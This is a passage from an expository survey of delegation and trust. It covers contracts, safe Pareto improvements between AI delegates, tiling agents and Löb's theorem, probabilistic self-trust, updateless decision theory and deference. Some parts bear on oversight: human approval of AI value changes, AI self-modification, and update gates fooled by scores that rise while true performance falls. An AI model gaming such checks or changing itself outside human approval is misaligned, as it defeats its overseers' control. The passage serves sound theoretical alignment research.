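A principal may instead know what the agent can do and what it costs the agent, but not how widely the results will vary. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows only the average measurement each level of effort produces. If a farmer's crop is worth 60 on average, it might be worth 60 every year, or 100 in six years out of ten and nothing in the others. A bonus of 50 for a crop worth at least 80 would pay the farmer nothing in the first case and an average of 30 in the second. A half share of the crop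 would pay an average of 30 in both, so the farmer would have the same reason to work either way.

Zuo proved that a linear contract is still at least as good as any other in the worst case, even if the agent has several tasks, each with its own measurement and rate of pay. The principal can therefore tolerate very noisy measurements, but she must know how their averages depend on effort. That relationship no longer holds if the agent finds a way to raise a measurement without the effort.

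### Changing the instructions without predicting the result

Guarantees are harder to give when two principals each send an agent to deal with the other's, because the result depends on how the agents play against each other. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether the principals can agree on better instructions even if neither can predict what the agents will do. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. They call it safe if this holds however the agents would have played under the original instructions.

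In their example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a delegate, Alice or Bob, who can send an army or only the country's leader, and can demand the desert or leave it to the other side. A country with an army can invade a country without one, which gives the invader 5 and the other country −5, so sending an army is always better and both delegates will do it. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

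The parliaments trust their delegates to judge the situation better than they could, but even excellent strategists may end up at war. So the parliaments now instruct the delegates to leave the armies at home and treat a clash between two demands as if it were a war. For example, each parliament could pay its delegate as if such a clash gave the country −3. When two unarmed delegates both demand the desert, there is actually no war and each country gets 1.

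| Delegates' choices | Countries' payoffs under the old instructions | Payoffs the delegates now act on | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choice as before, with different names for the options. If they would have gone to war, each country now gains 4, and otherwise nothing changes, so the parliaments don't need to know how likely war was.

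An ordinary compromise, in which each country takes 1, would be harder to reach because a parliament that expects its own delegate to win the desert would refuse it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a party may also pretend to expect victory to get a better deal. The new instructions avoid this dispute because they are better for both countries whichever parliament is right about who would win.

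Each parliament must be able to see the other's instructions and to bind its own delegate. Otherwise Bobbesia could accept the plan and then send an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each parliament tell its delegate to follow the new instructions if the other side's match them, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. Under modest assumptions about the delegates, neither parliament then gains if it alone changes its instructions. Human delegates could have contracts that refer to each other, and software delegates could be programs that both sides can read.

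The plan also needs two assumptions about how the delegates play. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. This is standard in game theory, though it can fail if the delegates can make further commitments or will meet repeatedly. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. To show that such delegates are possible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine them looking up each game in a book that gives one piece of advice for all versions of the same game.

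The second assumption is more doubtful. Names can affect people's choices, as when two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a place both go to a famous landmark. The delegates might also care about their countries rather than their instructions. They would then know that a clash is harmless and might demand the desert more boldly. If Bob would have given way to an army but now insists, Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2, and the improvement was not safe. So a parliament needs to know that its delegate will take the artificial payoffs as seriously as real ones, even though it does not have to predict the delegate's decision.

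Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource while each chooses between two projects. The first robot always has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second restricts its access, which makes both less productive. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and adjust its goals so that it chooses between the projects as before. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose. The same idea may help an outsider who sets the rules for other people. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines when such a person can tell that one game will have a better outcome than another without knowing how people will play either.

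### Payments, bets and bargaining over the improvement

Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players make payments as well, and use the game of chicken to show how an outsider can help. Two drivers each choose whether to dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The payoffs therefore total 6 in every outcome except the crash.

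The drivers write down their choices before they play, having promised to play out a harmless result whatever they write. But if both write "dare", each must still end up with −9, because otherwise daring would be less risky and they might choose differently. So they sell an outsider the right to collect the 24 they save by not crashing if both write "dare", and the outsider pays in advance. If the outsider thinks that each driver will dare with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers split this sum, so each is 1/3 better off whatever they write. They don't need to estimate any probabilities themselves, and the outsider takes the risk. To keep the sale from influencing their choices, the drivers must not learn the price until they have played.

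Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested direct payments between players in random two-player games, using 50,000 of each size from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements substantially more common, and larger, than earlier methods did. But they tended to make it harder to agree on a particular improvement, because players can use payments to shift the gains from one to the other.

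The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to use safe improvements to prevent conflict between AI systems, lists this choice among several reasons parties might not adopt one. Each side may insist on its favourite improvement and reopen the dispute that the improvement was meant to settle. A party may also fear that the other will demand more once conflict is less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that change a bad result into a better one only after their usual strategies have failed to coordinate. According to the Center, the paper identifies conditions under which each party would choose to take part. The parties must be able to verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances, and must not expect anyone who refuses the improvement to bargain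 harder as a result.

An earlier commitment can also rule out an improvement that everybody would later want. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution. A system can make threats less harmful by giving its successor an extra goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of its original goals. But if a war had left nobody to approve the change, the rule would prevent it. The developers could add an exception, but only if they thought of this case when they wrote the rule.

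## Trusting an unpredictable successor by proof

Developers could let an AI system build its own replacements, provided it first proves each one safe, instead of requiring human approval for changes to its values. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied very simple agents that work under this condition. They say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design will approve successors of the same design, so the design can repeat like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design does not tile, because a theorem limits what a mathematical system can prove about itself.

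### Two registers

One of their examples uses two computer registers, each storing a number. The payoff is 20 if the numbers end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, 0 if the registers are unchanged, and −1000 otherwise. An agent may act only when it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that it will either meet the goal or leave the registers unchanged.

Suppose the agent, here called the parent, would rather build a faster successor than search for the numbers itself. Building a successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that building it is safe. The parent can read the successor's code, which contains the same rule as its own. The successor will write a pair of numbers only after proving, from the same axioms the parent uses, that the pair is safe.

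If the parent knew that the successor would write 2 and 6, it could finish the proof by checking their sum and product. But then the parent would already have solved the problem, and by Vinge's principle it can't generally foresee what a more capable successor will do. The proof can therefore refer to the successor's actions only in general terms, using "for every action".

Let *T* be the axioms and rules that both agents use, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". The parent would like to argue as follows.

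1. For every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, then □Safe(*b*). The parent knows this from the successor's code.
2. Suppose the successor does some action *b*. Then □Safe(*b*).
3. Therefore Safe(*b*).
4. So whatever the successor does is safe, and the parent may build it.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. That *T* proves an action safe is one claim, and that the action is safe is another. To get from one to the other, the parent must hold that whatever the successor proves is true:

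□Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*), for every action *b*.

The parent has to prove this within *T*, but it can't if *T* is consistent, even though it relies on *T* for everything else it does.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb answered him in 1955. Löb's theorem covers any system with a mechanically checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic. If such a system proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system already proves the statement. With ⊢ for "proves":

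if *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a twelve-line proof that uses a self-referential sentence ψ, meaning "if ψ is provable, then φ". Kurt Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. The main steps follow.

1. Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. From ψ and □ψ together, φ follows. So if *T* proves both ψ and □ψ, it also proves φ.
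3. Whenever *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof. So □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption gives □ψ → φ.
5. But that is just what ψ says, so *T* has now proved ψ.
6. Therefore *T* proves □ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

Suppose both registers start at zero. Writing 3 and 5 would give the right sum but a product of 15, with a payoff of −1000. The parent's statement of trust covers every action, so it implies that if *T* proves that writing 3 and 5 is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that writing 3 and 5 is safe. A parent that could vouch for its successor on every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, so its proofs wouldn't show which actions are safe.

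The pair 2 and 6 doesn't raise this difficulty, because *T* can prove directly that it is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the theorem as saying that a proof system can trust itself only where it already knows the answer. Such trust doesn't help a parent that wants a successor to find answers the parent lacks.

If *T*'s axioms are true, the successor will write a correct pair or do nothing, so the theorem does not show that the successor is dangerous. A person who accepts those axioms can conclude that the successor will behave this way, but the parent can't justify the same conclusion from *T* alone. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

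Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that a smaller concession, which would let the parent infer "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)" from "for every *n*, *T* proves *A*(*n*)", also fails. Let *A*(*n*) say that *n* does not encode a proof in *T* of 0 = 1. If *n* encodes no such proof, *T* can prove *A*(*n*) by a mechanical check. If *n* does encode one, *T* is contradictory and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so the concession would let *T* prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

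### Successors that get weaker

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let *T*₁ contain all of *T*₀ plus the principle that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. A parent that reasons in *T*₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in *T*₀. But the successor can't approve a copy of itself, only something that uses a still weaker system. A line of successors that begins with *T*₁₀₀ can descend a hundred times before it reaches *T*₀. Logicians can extend the numbering past the finite numbers with ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

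Someone who wants a thousand generations can start at *T*₁₀₀₀, and the principles lost at each level would rarely matter for a problem like the two registers. But any small change to the agent's code may count as a new generation. An agent that revises itself every second would use up a thousand levels in under 17 minutes, after which it could no longer approve its own improvements.

### The waterfall and the button nobody presses

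Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of systems, *W*₀, *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, in which each one can prove the next one trustworthy and none is the weakest. People call it Marcello's waterfall, after his first name. In outline, *W*ₙ contains the principle that if no number up to *n* encodes a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, then whatever *W*ₙ₊₁ proves is true. A computer can check the condition for any particular *n*, and nearly all mathematicians expect it to hold every time. So each agent can approve its successor, and the line can continue indefinitely.

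The drawback is that every system in the sequence proves that set theory is contradictory. If the condition held for every *n*, the chain of trust would never end, and each system can prove, by an argument like Löb's, that this is impossible. Each system therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*. It does not prove which *n*, so it remains consistent, but it has proved something that is almost certainly false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly describes agents that trust their future selves without reason as consistent but unsound.

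In the procrastination paradox, agents act on false theorems of this kind. Suppose somebody has to press a button, and any day will do. Monday's agent can press it or leave it to Tuesday's agent, which takes an action only if it can prove that somebody will then press the button on Tuesday or later. Tuesday's agent always has such an action, since it can press the button itself. Monday's agent trusts Tuesday's proofs, concludes that somebody will press the button, and does nothing. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on. Every agent has a proof that somebody will press the button, but nobody ever does.

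*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to a chain of reasoning with no starting point, in which every agent's confidence depends on the next agent's. If the chain must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a last day, somebody will press the button. A reader in the discussion there finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning break down in infinite situations that seem unlikely to arise. The reply is that people see at once that the button will only get pressed if they press it now, and a good theory of reasoning should account for that. In practice, a deadline seems the sensible remedy because it leaves the last agent nobody to rely on, though it also makes the chain finite again.

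A modified design, the consistency waterfall, requires less trust. Each agent assumes only that its successor's system is free of contradictions. This is enough when the goal is to keep something from ever happening. Suppose the successor proved that its action would never cause a spill, and a spill then occurred in the world it was reasoning about. A finite calculation could confirm the spill, so the successor's system would prove both that it happened and that it never would, which a consistent system can't do. But a consistent system could wrongly prove that somebody will eventually press a button, because no finite calculation can show that nobody ever will. So an agent that assumes only consistency can't use its successor's proof to justify waiting.

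According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a workshop on these designs, the consistency waterfall avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Its agents still can't trust exact copies of themselves. Whenever such an agent examines its own code, it wants to replace itself with the next version.

### An unspecified number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe, lets parent and successor use the same system. It introduces an unspecified whole number, κ. In a simple version, the goal becomes "nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps". The system also contains a limited principle of trust, under which whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1, if κ is above zero.

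Suppose a successor will start one step from now and will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after it starts. By the principle of trust, the parent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for at least the first κ − 1 of those steps. If the parent can also show that the step before the successor starts is safe, it has proved safety for κ steps from now, as required. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor. Since the proof does not depend on the value of κ, it covers any number of steps.

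The same feature prevents procrastination. To leave the button to its successor, an agent would have to prove that somebody will press it within κ steps even when κ is 1. It can't prove this, so it has to press the button itself.

When the agent meets a copy of itself facing the same decision now, the copy's proof guarantees only κ − 1 steps, one fewer than the agent needs. So the agent can rely on its copies for later decisions but can't save itself work by imitating one. Yudkowsky thought this design met the demand for self-trust only technically, because the agent trusts its later versions merely because they come later.

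### Acting on what is provable

Löb's theorem also hinders ordinary cooperation. In one of Weaver's examples, a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved some statement *A*. The machine may act if *A* is true, but it has learned only that *A* is provable. It has to check the whole proof line by line, although it already knows the proof will pass. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that has the same problem with its own notebook. The agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it down, and a week later can conclude only that it once had a proof.

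The simplest remedy changes what the machine may do but not its beliefs. If proving *A* permits an action, then proving that *A* is provable permits it too. But the machine might prove that *A* is either true or provable without being able to tell which. That should be enough to permit the action, but neither rule covers it. Ignoring every mention of provability would cover this case but permit too much. For example, arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

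Weaver therefore adds a new term, "assertible", for statements that someone would be fully justified in asserting. Every truth is assertible, but the system has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true, which is how it avoids Löb's theorem. It can prove that everything it proves is assertible. The machine may then act on an assertible statement as it would on a true one. Weaver proved that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical statement, or that such a statement is assertible.

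This deals with the assistant and the notebook. A successor that acts for itself is a harder case, because the parent has to approve in advance every judgment it might make. One solution is to let the successor think but not act. The parent then receives theorems and decides how to act on them, but a slow parent may become the bottleneck for a fast assistant.

Weaver also offers a way to let the successor act. The first agent needs a proof that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second agent needs κ₂ = κ₁ − 1 repetitions, and the number keeps decreasing forever with each later agent. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite part of the sequence is possible, so the assumption adds no contradiction. Weaver calls the system nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has any standard solution. It is hard to say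 what the guarantee is worth, because it contains a number with no definite value.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets a program to accept a copy of itself by changing what the program has to prove. The program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in every chain of successors that starts with it.

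In the obvious design, a program is good if every such chain keeps taking the chocolate, and the program accepts any successor that *T* proves good. To approve a copy of itself, the program would have to show that every provably good program is good. Some possible programs refuse the chocolate, so they are certainly not good. The program would therefore have to show that *T* never proves the false statement that one of them is good, and by Löb's theorem a consistent *T* can't prove that.

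Under Payor's revised definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and approves only successors that *T* proves are good. The copy does both, so proving that it is good takes one line. The program shows that a proof of safety will exist for any new successor it approves, without having to show that such proofs are true.

People who rely on the program still have to believe *T*'s proofs before they can conclude that every program in the chain will take the chocolate. This seems acceptable when *T* is ordinary arithmetic, which people trust anyway. Payor calls the method brittle and says someone had proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier. The method also rejects some harmless successors, such as a program that accepts its own successor on a proof that the successor can be proved good.

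### From logical agents to working systems and people

Programs already copy and rewrite other programs without proving anything, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the obstacle stops anyone from building machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the obstacle by treating it as a bar to fully certifying a successor. A parent with *T*₁ can certify a successor with *T*₀, and people can certify a machine by using assumptions that the machine lacks.

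The parent can often also avoid the problem by choosing a simpler successor. Suppose the successor adds and multiplies its two numbers before writing them, and stops if the results aren't 8 and 12. The parent can prove this design safe because the proof concerns one short calculation instead of everything that *T* might prove. The problem arises when the successor is allowed to act on any theorem it finds.

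*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working programming language in which a program can alter the interpreter that runs it, but only with a proof that everything that worked before will still work the same way. The system accepted a change that makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. A person or a language model can write the proof, and a small checker that people already trusted verifies it. The checker does not have to prove its own reliability, so Löb's theorem does not interfere.

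Replacing proofs with tests loses part of the guarantee. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) considered an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update to an agent. They proved that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, even if it can use randomness and err up to a third of the time. For a deterministic gate, the proof builds an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. An agent that requires proofs aims for less, since it may reject good successors as long as it never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues found that a gate can accept every improvement and nothing else if it judges a limited list of updates by a score it can compute in limited time. But they also constructed a series of updates in which that score rises every round while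 the agent's true performance falls.

Ahrenbach argues that any logic of human-like belief must account for Löb's theorem, because people can think about self-referential sentences. The standard logic of knowledge assumes that whatever someone knows is true. In that logic, the theorem implies that anyone who can form self-referential sentences knows every statement. Ahrenbach avoids this result by weakening the axioms. Real people don't reason from a fixed list of axioms, and they trust their own notebooks every day. They probably avoid the result even without weaker axioms, because the proof requires them to draw every consequence of their beliefs.

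Informal trust has its own weakness, because small risks of error accumulate over a long series of decisions. Someone with a 99% chance of being right about each change, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance of being right about a hundred changes in a row. A proof that covers all later generations would avoid this accumulation. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of reasoning abstractly about a successor.

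The model assumes that the parent can read the successor's code, knows how its world works and can write down its goal. The homeowner can't read her builder's mind, doesn't know what lies under her kitchen, and would struggle to define a good kitchen completely. Even when a program's code is readable, something unforeseen may happen, such as a second program overwriting the registers. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply, because it assumes that no such program exists.

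The goals are also modest. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results cover only limited ways of choosing, such as accepting any option above some threshold. The agent with the registers accepts a payoff of 0 as readily as 20, so a successor that never does anything would satisfy it. Most planners want a successor that chooses well among uncertain results, which requires comparing probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

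## Trusting an unpredictable successor by probability

An agent that weighs probabilities can trust its successor if it expects leaving the successor alone to turn out at least as well as changing it. It doesn't need a proof that the successor's actions are safe. Löb's theorem no longer holds when "proved" is replaced with "very probable".

Let *F* be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove "if I prove *F*, then *F* is true". But an agent can accept a probabilistic form of this self-trust, "if I give *F* a probability of at least 90%, then *F* is true", without accepting *F*. If the agent knows that *F* is absurd and that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, it can work out that it gives *F* almost no probability. The "if" part is then false, so the conditional is true.

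Löb's proof requires that a system that has proved something can also prove that it has done so. The equivalent step fails for probabilities because an agent can't know its own probabilities exactly. For example, the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%" is true if the agent gives it 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. An agent that knew its own probability exactly would have to be certain that the sentence was true or certain that it was false, and would be wrong either way. The agent avoids this contradiction if it knows its own probabilities only to within some margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Löb's argument has to return to exactly the probability it started from, and the margin prevents that.

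This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that any particular agent would trust its successors. Demski and colleagues set out to show that. They define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first would not prefer to do so. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. The two agents may be the same machine at different times.

### Paying Omega

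Ordinary maximisers of expected payoff often fail this test. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that updates on the coin will therefore refuse, although its earlier self would have wanted to rewire it to pay. This is another case of time inconsistency, even though the agent's goals never changed.

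Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in the same year. A UDT agent keeps using the probabilities it started with. It chooses the response to its present situation that it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays the $10. It acts as if it had signed a contract before the toss, even though no deposit or court holds it to the terms.

The theory has two versions. Let a policy π list an action for every observation *o* the agent might make, let π\* stand for the agent's own policy, and let *E* be the expected value of the payoff *u* under the starting probabilities. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole list at once:

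π\* = the π with the highest *E*(*u* | π\* = π).

UDT 1.0 chooses each entry separately:

π\*(*o*) = the action *a* with the highest *E*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*).

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when separate decisions have to match. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If a UDT 1.0 agent starts out 80% sure that its other press will be red, then red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it presses red. It may well do this both times and get $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole lists that cover both presses, so it presses green twice.

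### The tiling theorems

Any theorem of this kind has to assume that the world is fair, because otherwise somebody could simply pay agents to rewrite themselves. Imagine a robot that can solder a change into its own circuits so that it will turn left tomorrow. Another robot only pretends to solder, and turns left tomorrow by choice. Demski and colleagues say that the two have the same effective policy, written eff(π), which is the outward behaviour without any self-modification. Their fairness assumption is that only this behaviour affects the payoff:

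if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then *E*(*u* | π\* = π₁) = *E*(*u* | π\* = π₂).

UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because the agent can achieve the same result by acting as its modified self would, without changing its circuits.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every action in advance, so the earlier agent has no unpredicted decision to trust. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent this way, since real agents have to think afresh when a situation arises.

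UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but then it may have good reason to modify itself. In the button game it would gain by forcing its other press to be green. The second theorem rules out such cases with a coordination assumption. Let ρ be the policy that the agent will in fact follow. For any other policy π,

if *E*(*u* | π\* = π) ≥ *E*(*u* | π\* = ρ), then *E*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = π(*o*)) ≥ *E*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = ρ(*o*)) for every *o*.

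Under this condition, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

If fairness and coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. By fairness, eff(ρ) is as good as ρ, so by coordination, the action that eff(ρ) lists for that observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action involves no self-modification, so this contradicts the strict preference.

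This result depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The theorem assumes that the agent already thinks well of its later decisions, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Concluding from this that the agent trusts those decisions is somewhat circular.

They therefore offer a third theorem, in which the agent knows only that its later action will be whichever one UDT 1.0 rates highest. This respects Vinge's principle better, but it needs the assumption of "faith in joint argmax". Roughly, the agent must value "my later self will take the best action" at least as highly as the best action it could name today. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also covers only self-modifications that change a single later decision.

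### Learning what the later choice is worth

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to do without that foresight. If the agent undervalues its later choice by up to ε, the proof does not increase the error, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and keeps testing whether rival recommendations deliver the promised rewards, the average error tends to zero.

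This approach can lead the agent to choose the worse action when one decision carries information about another. Suppose an action is worth 0.9 if the agent's other decision goes well and 0.2 if it goes badly, while an alternative is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better either way. But if taking it is a sign that the other decision will go badly, and taking the alternative is a sign that it will go well, the agent values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the alternative. The main result assumes that decisions are not linked in this way.

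The paper gives two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can restrict itself to situations where it can check that its chosen action is best whatever it does in other situations, though it may then miss the best overall result. Or it can commit to trying every combination of actions forever, at longer and longer intervals. The second method works only for an agent that acts many times and can survive every experiment.

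Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error. That average can shrink to zero while the agent still, on rare occasions, prefers to rewrite itself, and a single rewrite may be permanent. This seems a serious gap for a long-term plan, and the kind of proof Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted would have closed it.

### Preferring somebody else's judgement

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of when you should let someone else's opinion replace your own before you know what it is. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, answer that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own, while keeping your own payoffs.

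*Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. Suppose you believe the following about her.

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | Always |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | Never |

Together these imply a 40% chance of rain, which is your own forecast. Someone offers a bet that pays $10 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't. On your own, you would decline because you expect to lose $2. If Alice decides, she will accept on the days when she says 75% or 100%, and you will gain $2 on average over all days, so you should let her decide.

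She is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, because the true chance of rain is then 70%, and this leads her to accept some bets she should decline. If a bet wins $10 when it rains and loses $28 when it doesn't, she accepts at 75% because she expects to gain 50 cents, but on average she loses $1.40. You still gain about 20 cents on average by leaving the choice to her, because of the days when she is certain. In fact, for any bet on rain, leaving the choice to her is at least as good as deciding without her forecast. If you can hear her forecast first, you do better by treating her 75% as 70% and declining, which raises the average gain to about 67 cents. So a principal may be right to hand over the decision if that is the only option, but shouldn't simply copy her recommendation if they can read it first.

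Under an older principle called Reflection, if you learn that an expert's probability is 70%, you adopt 70% too. This goes wrong when experts doubt their own expertise. In an example from *Evidence* (Dorst 2016), three engineers have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe and reach 50%, 70% and 90%. The engineer at 70% leaned towards the pessimist but raised her estimate out of respect for the optimist. If she learned that 70% was the right response to the evidence, she would also learn that the optimist was wrong, and she should then drop to 60%.

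Some philosophers repaired the principle by telling people to adopt the opinion the expert would hold after learning who the expert is, but this permits too much. Suppose you think *a* and *b* are equally likely, exactly one is true, and an adviser always gives 80% to the false one. Anyone who lets this adviser choose a side in an even bet will lose every time. The repaired principle still allows you to defer to the adviser, because an adviser who learned which opinion was the expert one could work out the truth.

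Dorst and colleagues proved that wanting the expert to decide everything is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

*E*(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

Alice passes the test for trust on bets about rain, since it rains on exactly 75% of the days when she gives a 75% or higher chance of rain. To trust her, you need some idea of how her forecasts relate to the weather, but you don't need to predict what she will forecast.

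The faith assumption in the third tiling theorem has much the same form, with the agent's later self as the expert. Total trust describes what the later self's beliefs must be like to deserve that faith. Total trust doesn't help if the expert has other aims, because in this account Alice's probabilities decide the bet but the result is measured in your money.

### Held to an early self's ignorance

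A UDT agent keeps every commitment that its earliest self would have wanted, and that self knew very little. Suppose it started out 1% confident that it would find itself in a country whose king gives $1 million to anyone who would have burned their $5,000 savings in any other country. By those starting probabilities, being willing to burn the money gains $10,000 on average and costs $4,950 on average. So the agent burns its savings at home, even though it has long been certain that no such king exists.

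Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoner with limited computing power can believe almost anything before it has had time to think, and that being bound by those beliefs for ever seems unwise.

They also show that a UDT agent can still use evidence. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see twenty practice tosses all land heads. The next toss then has about a 95% chance of landing heads. If Omega's reward depends only on what you would do after seeing those twenty heads, paying costs $9.55 on average and gains $4.55, so a UDT agent refuses, as it does whenever the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the reward depends on what you would do across every sequence you might have seen, the agent pays as though the coin were fair. It uses evidence unless it thinks some reward elsewhere depends on ignoring that evidence. An agent with sensible starting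 beliefs would seldom think so, but Demski and colleagues don't yet know which conditions on those beliefs would be enough to ensure this.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that faces an unforeseen contingency, a possibility its starting beliefs left out altogether. They worry that AI systems may rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant, because in some conflicts whoever commits first wins.

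Their example is a game of chicken in which a woman plays against a driver who can predict her policy. If he dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. If he swerves and she dares, she gets 0. She commits to daring whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. He dares anyway, and she realizes only then that some drivers dare no matter whom they face.

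If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability *p* she should have given to such drivers at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the plan that would then have been best. Always daring would have been worth −10*p*, and swerving when he dares would have been worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 1/10. She doesn't raise *p* when he dares, because ordinary drivers could then make her swerve by daring.

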